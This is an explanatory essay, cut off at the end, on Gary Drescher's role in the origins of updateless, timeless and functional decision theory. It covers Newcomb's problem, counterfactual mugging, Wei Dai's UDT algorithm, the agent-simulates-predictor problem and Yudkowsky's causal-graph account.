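# Gary Drescher and the origins of updateless and functional decision theory

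## How can it be rational to act for something your action cannot cause?

According to functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), two theories of rational choice, an agent can have good reason to act for the sake of something its action does not cause. Wei Dai, a programmer, proposed UDT in 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on AI safety, set out FDT in a 2017 paper. The computer scientist Gary Drescher had already defended a similar claim in his 2006 book *Good and Real*.

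Drescher came to philosophy from AI. According to MDWiki's *Gary Drescher*, his earlier work was on the Schema Mechanism, a learning system inspired by Jean Piaget's account of how children's minds develop, and he spent 2001 and 2002 as a visiting fellow at Daniel Dennett's research centre at Tufts University before writing *Good and Real*. According to Penguin Random House's description of the book, he wanted to reconcile a purely mechanical universe with our impressions of our own existence. One of those impressions is that we make choices. If physics already settles what everyone will do, it's hard to see what is left to decide, and Drescher's answer leads him to a well-known puzzle about boxes.

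### Newcomb's problem

A benefactor shows you two boxes, a small transparent one that holds $1,000 and a large opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the large one. Before you arrived, the benefactor used a very reliable method to predict your choice, and put the million in the large box if and only if the method predicted that you would take that box alone. Nothing you do now will change what is inside.

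The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed about it ever since. Most of the disagreement is between two theories. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Let *q* be your probability that the million is there. Your choice has no effect on *q*, so the large box alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 to you, and both boxes are worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. You therefore take both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act you would most like to learn you had taken. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, your expected payoff is $900,000 given that you take one box and $101,000 given that you take both, so you take one. With these sums, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff at any accuracy above 50.05%.

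In terms close to Drescher's, the philosopher Paul Horwich asks in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* whether we should act only for the sake of what we might bring about, or whether a high correlation between our action and something desirable is motive enough. David Lewis, who took both boxes, based his case in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) on the claim that if he took only one box, he would be a thousand dollars poorer than he will be after taking both. That conditional holds only if we keep the contents of the boxes fixed while we imagine the different choice. Lewis therefore set aside "backtracking" conditionals, in which we reason from a different act today to a different past that would have led to it. Drescher's case depends on allowing some of them.

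### Choosing in a deterministic world

Drescher retold the argument in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, a talk he gave at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He begins with a computer program that simulates a small world with agents in it. The program specifies the starting conditions and the rule for calculating what follows, so everything that happens is determined. One agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and fall if it moved left. Since it prefers fruit to falling, it moves right.

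Drescher thinks the agent did choose, because choosing is a computation that picks an action according to how desirable things would be if the agent took it. He argues that saying no choice occurred because the outcome was settled in advance is like saying that nobody adds up a list of numbers because the total was settled in advance. In a passage of *Good and Real* that Tom Clark quotes in his 2006 review of the book, Drescher likewise points out that a motor whose spinning was predetermined still exerts force.

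So a fixed future doesn't make choosing futile. A fatalist agent that did nothing in particular because nothing can change would miss the fruit. Anyone designing agents to reach their goals would therefore give them a choice process, and we could expect natural selection to favour one too. One reader of the talk's transcript thought Drescher conceded too much to the fatalist by calling actions inalterable. A different action is incompatible with the laws and the earlier state of the world taken together, but that doesn't make it impossible in itself. The reader added that the main argument survives this correction, which seems right, since Drescher needs only the claim that deliberation works in a deterministic world.

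To stay off the cliff, the agent has to consider what would happen if it moved left, even though it never does. Choice therefore depends on a link between a possible action and what would be the case if the agent took it. Drescher calls this link the "would be if" relation or, more formally, the subjunctive relation, and the question is whether it has to be causal. It is causal in the example of the fruit and the cliff, but in his next example the relation holds without a causal link.

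Suppose the universe is deterministic, and let P be a predicate that is true of the total state of the universe at a moment exactly when the laws of physics, applied to that state, specify that Drescher's right hand is raised a billion years later. If Drescher wants P to have been true of the universe a billion years ago, he need only raise his hand now, and if he wants it to have been false, he need only keep his hand down. Neither choice changes the past or causes anything in it, at least in the ordinary sense in which causes come before their effects. Yet he cannot sensibly raise his hand and expect P to have been false. Drescher concludes that he has exactly as much choice about P as he has about his hand, and that if he wanted P to have been true but kept his hand down because the past is out of reach, he would be giving up something he wanted.

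P is a property of the earlier state, although it is fair to object that P is a roundabout description of the hand and that nobody has ever cared about it. The example also shows how Drescher's view conflicts with a common way of thinking about the past. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing determinism and CDT, lists as an intuition that if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would not have been changed. Drescher agrees that nobody changes the past, but he denies that the past would have been just the same if you had chosen differently. Schwarz notes that rejecting an intuition of this sort is widely thought to cause problems for CDT.

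Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the raised-hand example, but with money at stake. In Drescher's version, the benefactor takes a detailed snapshot of the local state of the universe a few minutes before you choose and runs a simulation from it, faster than real time. You take the large box alone if and only if the state at the time of the snapshot was one that leads, by physical law, to your doing so. The simulation showed you taking it alone, and the benefactor put the million in, if and only if the state was of that kind. You can't cause the million to be there, but on this argument you still have a choice about whether it is.

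A two-boxer can reply that the game may be rigged to punish rational people, like an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher finds this suspect, because the exam candidate doesn't know about the marking scheme and the Newcomb player does. Some defenders of CDT would doubt that this settles the matter by itself, and they'd have a point, because the two-boxer already knows the rules. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the two-boxer grants that the predictor rewards only irrational dispositions, but answers that it is already too late to do anything about that. Drescher's objection helps only someone who already accepts that the contents of the box would have been different if the player had chosen differently.

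### When both boxes are transparent

Drescher then makes the large box transparent as well. If the predictor merely had to match your actual choice, some players would make the game impossible. One such player takes both boxes on seeing the million and only the large box on seeing it empty. Either prediction about this player would be wrong, because predicting one box means putting the million in, which leads them to take both, and predicting two means leaving it out, which leads them to take one.

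The actual rule avoids this. The predictor runs a simulation on the tentative assumption that you will see $1 million in the large box, and fills the real box if and only if the simulated you takes that box alone. The predictor ignores what you would do on seeing an empty box. The contrary player therefore causes no contradiction. In the simulation they see the million and take both boxes, so the predictor leaves the large box empty, and they then take only the empty box. A later LessWrong post, *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, uses the same rule. A player can take one box or two in each of the two situations, so there are four kinds of player.

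| On seeing the million | On seeing the large box empty | Large box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the large box alone | Takes the large box alone | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes the large box alone | Takes both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | Empty | $1,000 |
| Takes both | Takes the large box alone | Empty | $0 |

Now suppose you walk in and see the million. Drescher advises taking only the large box and leaving the visible thousand, for the same reason as before. If you took both, the earlier state of the universe would have been one that leads you to take both on seeing a million, and the predictor would have left the large box empty. He openly acknowledges how odd it is that the box would not contain the million if you took both, even though you can see the million in it.

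EDT no longer supports Drescher's one-boxing once you have seen the million, because taking both boxes is then better news than taking one, by exactly $1,000. Schwarz accordingly reports that EDT implies two-boxing in the transparent case. (He found that many of his students who took one box in the original problem came to agree that their reasoning applied to the transparent version, so they weren't following EDT either.) The subjunctive relation therefore can't be ordinary conditional probability given everything you have observed.

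Drescher concedes that he can't decisively argue for such a counterintuitive conclusion in a short talk, so he offers a comparison. People disposed to take only the large box on seeing the million get $1 million, while people disposed to take both boxes whatever they see never see the million and get $1,000. That is a fair argument for wanting the one-boxing disposition. Schwarz, writing on functional decision theory, disputes that it also shows the act is rational once the money is in front of you. The FDT paper gives its own analysis of the case. Drescher goes further in the book's dual-simulation problem, where he argues for giving up the thousand even when the large box is empty.

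### From the Prisoner's Dilemma to ethics

Drescher wants a conclusion about ordinary life, where there are no perfect predictors, so he turns to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect", at the same time and without communicating. If both cooperate, each gets $99. If both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player cares only about their own winnings in this single game.

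Defecting earns a dollar more whatever the other player does, $100 rather than $99 or $1 rather than nothing. Standard game theory therefore recommends it, and two players who follow that advice get $1 each. Drescher stipulates that both players are competent enough to find the correct answer, and that each knows this about the other. Each player can then reason that if they, as someone who solves the problem correctly, were to cooperate, then cooperating would be what correct solvers do, and the other player would cooperate too. The same reasoning applies to defecting. Each player is therefore choosing between $99 and $1, and cooperates. Drescher compares this to predicting what another competent person will get when adding two numbers, which you can do by adding them yourself.

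The comparison with addition can also be used against Drescher. If I were to write 13 as the sum of 5 and 7, it would follow that I had made a mistake, not that every competent adder writes 13. A defender of CDT can likewise say that the correct answer is to defect, that both of us will find it, and that if I were to cooperate, I would no longer be a correct solver. Drescher needs us to hold my competence fixed and let the correct answer vary with my choice, but the stipulation that both players are competent doesn't require that.

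Real people are seldom so symmetrical, but Drescher thinks the lesson extends to them. The person you help needn't be the person who helps you, since your decision about one stranger may resemble another stranger's decision about you. The person who helps you may never learn what you did. You may even know already that they have helped. You would then be acting for the sake of something you know you have, like someone who can see the million in the transparent box. Drescher notes the resemblance to the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative. He thinks he has found a reason, grounded in your own goals, to sometimes do things that cause you a net loss and someone else a net gain.

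*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a LessWrong post, summarises Drescher's argument in the book's chapter on ethics. He argues that people tend to call an action selfish when the person acting considers only causal links between means and ends, and ethical when the person also implicitly recognises non-causal ones. An ideal agent choosing an ice cream needs to consider only causal links. But if eating its favourite flavour would shorten a stranger's life, the agent will also notice that others in the same position would choose alike, for the same reason. In a passage quoted in the post, Drescher suggests that the pull people feel towards altruism, like the pull towards one-boxing, is their practical recognition of non-causal links, and that natural selection favoured machinery that responds to links between means and ends whether or not they are causal.

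That is a speculation about evolution, and there is a simpler one. A commenter on the post argued that natural selection gave us an ordinary decision theory and adjusted what we care about. On this view, parents look after their children because they value their children's welfare, and people keep promises because they dislike breaking them. Both explanations predict much the same behaviour, so the feelings Drescher points to aren't much evidence for his relation over ordinary altruism.

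Drescher is more careful about the other gap, which is that the argument assumes everyone involved is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is. Douglas Hofstadter called this assumption superrationality. Drescher would like to show that a weaker link between choices holds among people of limited rationality, but in 2009 he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of this. With his payoffs, a weak link would be enough. Suppose your opponent would match your move with probability *p*, whichever move you made. Cooperating is then worth 99*p* dollars and defecting is worth 100 − 99*p*, so cooperating is better whenever *p* is above about 50.5%. The hard part is showing that the opponent *would* match you, in the sense that matters for choice, when all you have is a statistical tendency for similar people to act alike.

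### What is a subjunctive relation?

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Good and Real* on his blog in April 2009, accepted the book's conclusions about Newcomb's problem and cooperation but thought its account of the subjunctive relation failed. He describes the relation as intermediate between causation and correlation. He objects that it behaves a lot like a causal relation, and he can't see why we should treat it as more than a correlation unless it is equivalent to a causal relation. His solution is that taking one box does cause the money to be there. McCluskey thinks Drescher avoids this conclusion because he works with something like the everyday notion of choice. In McCluskey's view, a better notion would distinguish when you make a choice from when you notice, by introspection, that it has become irrevocable.

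Drescher's raised-hand example partly answers this question. A correlation can break down when you act on it, but in a deterministic universe you cannot raise the hand without P having been true. This link is firmer than a correlation, but it isn't a cause in the ordinary sense of one state of the universe producing the next. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) had already proposed such a category. He imagined a universe with two matching halves and an exact double of himself in the other half. If he wanted a bird killed there, he would only need to throw a stone in his own half. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and held that it guarantees that things get done just as well as true causation does.

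Drescher's account still lacks a rule for telling which facts vary with your choice. In the raised-hand example, physical law settles this. In the transparent-boxes problem, the relation between your choice and the fact has to override something you can see. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, physical law guarantees nothing about the other player, so the link rests entirely on the stipulation that both players are solving the same problem correctly. Drescher uses the same words for all three cases, but it isn't obvious that they describe a single relation.

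In an online discussion of the book, Wei Dai quoted McCluskey's review and said that he couldn't make sense of the relation either. He worried that neither evidential nor causal decision theorists seemed to feel any need to rebut Drescher or even comment on him. Dai also thought the chapter on ethics had a "fatal flaw" because Drescher had overlooked a difference between the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

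Philosophers had argued about that comparison for decades. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), Lewis held that the dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that it is rational to betray the other prisoner. In *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem* (2006), P. A. Woodward denied that the dilemma is a Newcomb problem. The incentives do look different. A Newcomb player who thinks up a clever reason to take both boxes gains nothing by it, because a good enough simulation will include that reason. But a prisoner who found a way to defect while a near-identical opponent still cooperated would gain a dollar, so each prisoner has a motive to look for one.

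Yudkowsky replied to Dai, agreeing about the incentives and suggesting that deciding to spend effort searching for a way to defect could itself count as a defection, or as a probabilistic one. If so, two players who reason alike would both see that searching leads to both of them searching, and neither would start. This seems promising for exact copies, but for players who merely resemble each other it brings back the problem of limited rationality that Drescher had left open. Yudkowsky was unbothered by the silence of the professional philosophers. He more or less sided with the critics about the relation itself, reading Drescher as making partial progress towards a solution rather than presenting something well defined. He also thought Drescher was trying to get far too much ethics out of decision theory.

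Drescher might not have objected to the charge of vagueness. In the same discussion, he said he had come to regard the book's approach to decision theory as inadequate. He had said in the 2009 talk that his arguments were intuitive and "not grounded in a precise and formal theory", and that a fully convincing case would need an account of the subjunctive relation, which he had not given. He meant his examples to show what answers such an account would have to give. He said the book sketches "what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". Unmodified EDT already recommends taking one box in Newcomb's original problem and both boxes when the million is in plain view, so the modification has to concern what an agent does with something it has already seen.

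## Why would an updateless agent pay for a reward it knows it has missed?

In the transparent-boxes problem, someone who leaves the visible thousand still gets the million. In Drescher's dual-simulation problem, in section 6.3 of *Good and Real*, the large box is also transparent, but you can see that it is empty. The benefactor ran two simulations of you instead of one, and a random event helped to determine whether you would get the million. You can deduce that the event went against you. Drescher argues that you should still leave the thousand in the small box, because if the event had gone the other way, you would have received the million only if you are someone who leaves the thousand in the situation you now face.

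A simpler game, with one simulation and a coin, has the same structure. The benefactor secretly tosses a fair coin. On tails, the large box stays empty. On heads, the benefactor fills it if and only if a simulation of you, seeing an empty box, leaves the $1,000. Suppose you find the box empty and are going to leave the $1,000. You can work out that the coin landed tails, because on heads the box would have been full, so you will go home with nothing. Yet people who would leave the $1,000 get at least $1 million half the time, while people who would take it always get exactly $1,000.

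### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an encounter with Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict your decisions. Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will bring you nothing.

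Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you for refusing. Nesov rules this out by having you first hear of the game after the coin has landed.

The standard theories, EDT and CDT, both favour paying if the agent can commit itself early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent would commit to paying at any time before it learned how the coin had landed, and would refuse afterwards. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega scans it to make the prediction, because a later commitment couldn't affect what Omega finds. After the scan it would refuse, even if it hadn't yet heard the result of the toss. An agent of either kind that expected games like this would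 have a reason to turn itself into one that pays.

Schwarz's objection to the transparent-boxes argument applies here too, since someone who sees that the coin has landed tails can accept all of this and still keep the $100. To defend paying, one has to hold that the act is justified because the policy of paying is justified.

CDT might recommend paying for a different reason. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating you, and the simulated you can't tell that it is a simulation, then for all you know you are the simulation. In that case, paying causes the real you to receive $10,000. LessWrong accepts that CDT and EDT agents who reason like this can reach the updateless answer. The argument works only if the predictor's model of you is detailed enough to share your doubt about whether you are a simulation, which matters for a problem Drescher posed later.

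A commenter on Nesov's post raised another difficulty with No-mega, an invented predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega is as likely to turn up as Omega, it is unclear why an agent should prepare only for Omega. If you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) on average and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better as long as *p* is below about 33%. The right policy therefore depends on which predictors you thought you might meet. This doesn't refute the case for paying, but it does mean that the advice to "use your original probabilities" is only as good as those probabilities.

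### Who thought of it first?

In a 2009 online discussion of Dai's theory, Yudkowsky referred to "Drescher's(?) Counterfactual Mugging". Dai corrected him, saying that both the problem and the idea of solving it by not updating were Nesov's. Dai described his own contribution as understanding Nesov and restating the solution more clearly. Drescher then joined the discussion and pointed to the dual-simulation problem in his book.

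He thought the two problems had the same core. In both, an agent should give up a small sum for the sake of a larger reward that it would have received, because of that sacrifice, if a random event had turned out differently. He and Nesov also both argued for using the original probabilities of the random event when making the decision, and Drescher held that this was right in general, "even in mundane scenarios". Both noted that paying is easier to defend if the event is quantum-mechanical and the many-worlds interpretation is true, since the original probabilities then describe branches of reality that all exist. (Nesov stipulates that his coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so his readers can't use this defence.)

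Drescher preferred Nesov's version. It needs one simulation instead of two, and Omega announces the result of the toss, which the agent in Drescher's version has to deduce. He also found the analysis by Nesov, Yudkowsky, Dai and others more formal than his own "ad hoc argument".

Drescher published a problem of this kind first, in 2006, and Nesov devised the version that people now use. Nobody in the exchange suggested that Nesov had taken it from the book. There may have been another independent discovery, since a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a similar problem by someone named Korff in 2007.

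### How Dai's algorithm works

Dai gave the no-updating idea a general form in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that knows its own source code. S receives an input X, which contains all the agent's memories and sensory data, and must return a decision, Y.

Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. If S returns Y on input X, then every part of the universe that runs S on X will get Y, as will every part that runs a logically equivalent program, such as an accurate prediction of S. The agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to, so Dai gives it a list of world-programs P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might run. Drescher later objected that writing such programs means already assuming what depends on a decision.

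When the input arrives, the agent considers each possible output in turn. It estimates how likely the world-programs are to run in each possible way if S returns that output, multiplies each probability by the utility of the result, and adds these up. It then returns the output with the highest total. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, the quantity to maximise is

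EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is a complete set of execution histories, U is the utility function, and M is what Dai calls the agent's "mathematical intuition". M supplies the probabilities. Dai assumed that the agent had such a faculty and said that how to build one was an open problem.

Dai's own example is counterfactual mugging, with the coin's sides swapped so that the agent is asked to pay on heads. The agent starts with $100. On heads, the world-program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it computes Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100".

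When the agent receives the input "heads", it knows that it has lost. But its output on this input affects both runs of the world-program, so it weighs each run at its original probability of one half. If it pays, it ends with $0 on heads and $10,100 on tails, for an expected value of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way. Paying is therefore better by $4,950, the difference Nesov calculated, so the agent pays. These figures assume that Omega is never wrong. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is better whenever that accuracy is above 50.5%.

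Dai shows that an agent that never updates can still learn from experience. He has the agent predict the colours of balls drawn without replacement from an urn with five red and five white ones, and scores the predictions. The best probability to give for red is 0.5 on the first ball and 4/9 after one red ball, the same as a Bayesian would give. The agent still considers the cases in which the first ball was white, but in those cases it never receives the input "one red ball so far", so they add the same amount to the expected score of every output it could give on that input. The agent therefore acts as if it had updated whenever its choice doesn't affect the other possibilities, but in counterfactual mugging its choice does affect them.

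Yudkowsky thought there might be an argument forcing agents to accept Dai's theory, since an agent expecting counterfactual muggings would want to behave this way. But he called one consequence of the theory "a huge bullet to bite". Suppose a fair coin is flipped. On tails you wake in a red room, while on heads one copy of you wakes in a red room and an unimaginably large number of copies wake in green ones. If you wake in a red room, you might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, because on heads you would almost certainly have seen green. Yudkowsky worked out that Dai's agent would act as if the chance of tails were still 50%.

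Dai had started from puzzles of this sort. In the discussion of his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), he explained that he began in 1997, before he had any interest in AI, by wondering how people would deal with probabilities once minds could be copied. The list includes the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper who may wake once or twice must say how a coin landed, and the more general problem of uncertainty about one's own place in the world. It also includes how to decide anything if all possible worlds exist, how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics, what decisions are, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of these problems originated with Drescher, although *Good and Real* covers Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai restricted the list to problems that came before his 2009 post, so it leaves out the one that Drescher later raised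 against UDT itself.

### Choosing a whole policy

In 2010 Dai found a bug in his algorithm. The algorithm chose the best output for the input it had received, and he had assumed this would produce good behaviour overall. *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* gives an apparent counterexample in which two identical agents receive different inputs and do best by returning different outputs. Neither can work out its own best output without knowing what the other will do.

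A simpler case appears on LessWrong. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pay nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take $20 whichever way the coin lands. But if it thinks its simulated counterpart has less than a one-in-three chance of choosing $20, then choosing $10 has the higher expected value, and the counterpart can reason the same way.

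Dai fixed this in UDT1.1 by having the agent choose a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent compares every mapping it could implement before considering its input. It picks the best one, then looks up the output for the input it received. In the coin case, the best mapping is "$20 whatever you see".

Choosing a whole policy at the start is easy to describe but infeasible to compute. *UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a series on turning the theory into a usable algorithm, estimates the number of policies as roughly the number of actions raised to the power of the number of possible histories. With two actions, two possible observations at each step and ten steps, there are already about 10^308 policies. The post adds that the agent must make all its choices when it knows least, and that the difficulty gets far worse once the agent is uncertain about mathematics as well as its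 surroundings.

### When the agent can compute the prediction

In April 2010, Drescher posed "agent simulates predictor" (ASP), a problem that depends on this second kind of uncertainty. It is a version of Newcomb's problem with an opaque large box. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, not on a detailed simulation. The agent runs UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. Drescher credited Dai and others with earlier versions. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes him presenting the difficulty as one that UDT already faced in some games between several agents.

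The agent begins by running the predictor's program and learning the prediction, a mathematical fact to which it now assigns probability 1. It holds that fact fixed when it considers taking one box and when it considers taking both. Whatever the prediction is, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor understands UDT well enough to foresee this without simulating anything, so it has left the large box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

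A weaker agent can't run the predictor's program. The agent knows only that the predictor understands how the agent decides, so it treats the prediction as depending on its choice, takes one box and gets $1 million.

Updatelessness doesn't help UDT in ASP because it applies only to observations. Dai's agent doesn't rule out possibilities based on what it observes, so even if it saw a million in a transparent box, it would still take only that box. In ASP, the agent has calculated something rather than observed it, and nothing in the algorithm makes it disregard the result. Choosing a whole policy doesn't help either if the agent finishes the calculation before it compares policies. The agent also can't suspect that it is itself a simulation, since the predictor never runs one.

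ASP seems fair enough in one respect, though it may seem to simply punish intelligence. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists a post on whether the problem is fair.

The predictor responds only to the choice it expects, so a powerful agent that reliably took one box would get the million like anyone else. An agent that misses the million does so because of how it uses its knowledge.

In 2011, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, built a formal model of the problem in which the agent has more computing power but the predictor reasons from stronger axioms. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two such arrangements, using Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is sound. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and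 so on down, and takes the first action it finds a proof for.

If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent can prove that it will take one box if and only if PA proves that it will. It can therefore prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It finds no proof of anything better, so it takes one box and gets the money. If the agent uses PA and the predictor uses ZFC, the agent can still check the predictor's entire search and prove what the large box contains, but it can't prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound. Its first successful proof is then always about taking both boxes. The predictor can prove this in advance, so it leaves the large box empty. An agent that can compute the prediction can therefore still get the $1,000,000 if it can also prove that the predictor's reasoning is sound.

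A commenter on the post observed that the losing agent doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it is arguably right to take both boxes. The commenter still worried that the agent can prove that taking one box would get it $0 but can't prove that taking one box would get it $1 million.

Another approach, taken in Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, is to choose a policy after only a little thought, before calculating the prediction, and then stick to it. The difficulty is knowing when to stop thinking. The agent has to stop before it has computed the prediction, but if it stops too soon, it may commit to something foolish. When several agents do this at once, each also has an incentive to commit before the others.

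An agent could instead refuse to run the simulation, which would leave it in the same position as the weaker agent. Drescher's 2016 variants rule this out by requiring the agent to complete the simulation. The agent then knows the prediction and still needs a reason to take one box, much like someone who can see a million dollars in a transparent box.

Others doubt that the set-up makes sense. An agent with far more computing power than the predictor could calculate the prediction and do the opposite, so it isn't clear how the agent could conclude that the predictor is reliable. It might learn this by playing many similar games, but then any solution has to explain what it learns from them. The AI Alignment Forum's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists further attempts, including one that uses "second-level oracles" and one based on asymptotic decision theory.

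In November 2026, LessWrong's page on UDT still described uncertainty about logic and mathematics as not properly formalised, and as the focus of much research on the theory. Until someone formalises it, Dai's "mathematical intuition" remains a placeholder. In ASP, the obvious way of filling it in costs the agent $999,000.

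## What counts as depending on a decision?

Dai's agent uses its "mathematical intuition" to judge what else would be true if it returned a particular output. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) offers a more definite procedure, based on diagrams of cause and effect. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai wrote that there seemed to be little hope of Yudkowsky publishing TDT soon. Within a week Yudkowsky posted a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and he followed it with a paper in 2010.

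A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the result of the abstract computation it carries out. Many people and machines can carry out the same abstract computation, such as the sum 5 + 7, in different places, and the answer is the same everywhere. If a predictor simulates the agent, the simulation carries out the same computation as the agent, so the agent treats its choice as settling what both do.

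### Surgery on a causal graph

A causal graph has a node for each uncertain thing and an arrow from each cause to its effects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl helped develop a standard way of using these graphs to calculate what would happen if something were different. You cut the arrows that lead into the node for that thing, set its value, and recalculate the probabilities of everything downstream, leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

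As Yudkowsky reads it, CDT performs this surgery on the agent's physical act. In Newcomb's problem, your state before the prediction influences both your act and the prediction. Cutting the arrow into your act separates it from that earlier state, which is why CDT recommends both boxes. TDT adds a node for the result of your decision computation, with arrows running from it to your act and to the predictor's simulation of you. The agent performs the surgery there. Setting the node to "one box" changes the simulation as well, so the predictor fills the box. In symbols, the agent picks the action A that maximises

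Σ_O U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe),

where O is an outcome, U(O) is its utility, and □→ means "would lead to", as calculated by surgery on the graph.

Under TDT, not every correlation is a reason to act. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent wouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. A TDT agent first takes account of its own starting state, including its desire to smoke. That desire already reveals the gene, so the decision adds no further evidence, and the agent smokes. This works only if the agent can inspect its own desires, and Yudkowsky concedes that his formulation of TDT doesn't cover agents that can't.

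In Parfit's Hitchhiker, you are dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who predicts people well will take you to the city only if he expects you to pay him $100 on arrival. Followers of CDT and EDT would keep the money once they reached the city, so the driver leaves them in the desert. A TDT agent pays. It already knows that the driver rescued it, but the rescue depends on its decision computation, so it recalculates the rescue along with everything else and concludes that a refuser would have died. By the same reasoning, it leaves the visible thousand in the transparent-boxes problem. Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* also derives mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

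Yudkowsky claimed success for TDT only on problems where your payoff depends on what you decide and not on how you reach the decision. A commenter on the 2009 summary found a simple case outside that class. You submit an AI to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 5 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 6 while the cooperator gets nothing. The other AIs all run TDT. They know what you submitted, but each is equally likely to be facing your AI or another TDT agent. If you submit a CDT agent, it will defect. The others expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate, and your AI gets 6. A TDT agent would get only 5. Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma and wondered whether the TDT agents might defect against anyone who submitted a CDT agent, to discourage the practice. He listed the question of which side sets its policy first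 as one of the open problems.

### Does TDT assume that you should take one box?

In August 2009, Drescher raised a more basic worry, that Yudkowsky might simply be postulating the one-box answer. CDT and TDT both alter a node and recalculate what follows, but they disagree in Newcomb's problem because TDT alters the predictor's copy of the computation together with your own. If altering both is just a stipulation, a two-boxer has no reason to accept it.

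Yudkowsky replied in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) with an argument about two calculators, which begins with two envelopes. Suppose someone on Earth puts copies of one letter into both, then sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. If you haven't read the letter, opening one envelope tells you what is in the other. If you read it before it was copied, opening one tells you nothing new about the other. In causal graphs generally, once you know all the common causes of two things, and know nothing about their common effects, your remaining uncertainty about one should be independent of your uncertainty about the other.

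Yudkowsky then replaces the envelopes with two calculators, both set to multiply 123 by 456, and sends one to Mars and the other to Venus. You can examine every part of them before they leave, so you know their common physical causes completely. But if you haven't done the multiplication yourself, you still don't know what either screen will show, and if you hear that the one on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. The rule for causal graphs allows this inference only if the calculators have another common cause that you haven't observed. Yudkowsky concludes that the graph needs a node for the result of 123 × 456, with arrows to both screens. An agent that knows its own source code and the predictor's, but not yet its own decision, is in the same position. Its uncertainty about its act is correlated with its uncertainty about the box, so the graph needs a node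 for the result of the agent's computation.

This is a good argument for the extra node, but it answers only part of Drescher's worry, because a causal decision theorist could add the node and still perform the surgery on the physical act. To rule that out, Yudkowsky needs a further argument about where to perform the surgery. He points out that a CDT agent calculates with false probabilities. When it considers taking both boxes, it gives the million the same chance as it would for anyone, although two-boxers almost never find it. He also argues that an agent can't infer its own output from its inputs while still computing it, because that would lead to an infinite regress, so the output is the natural place for the surgery. These considerations favour TDT, but a two-boxer who cares only about what the act brings about can resist them.

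Yudkowsky also admitted that he couldn't say in general how to draw the graph. He had no full account of computations that depend on one another, are only loosely correlated, or reason about one another without an exact simulation.

### Choosing which facts to ignore

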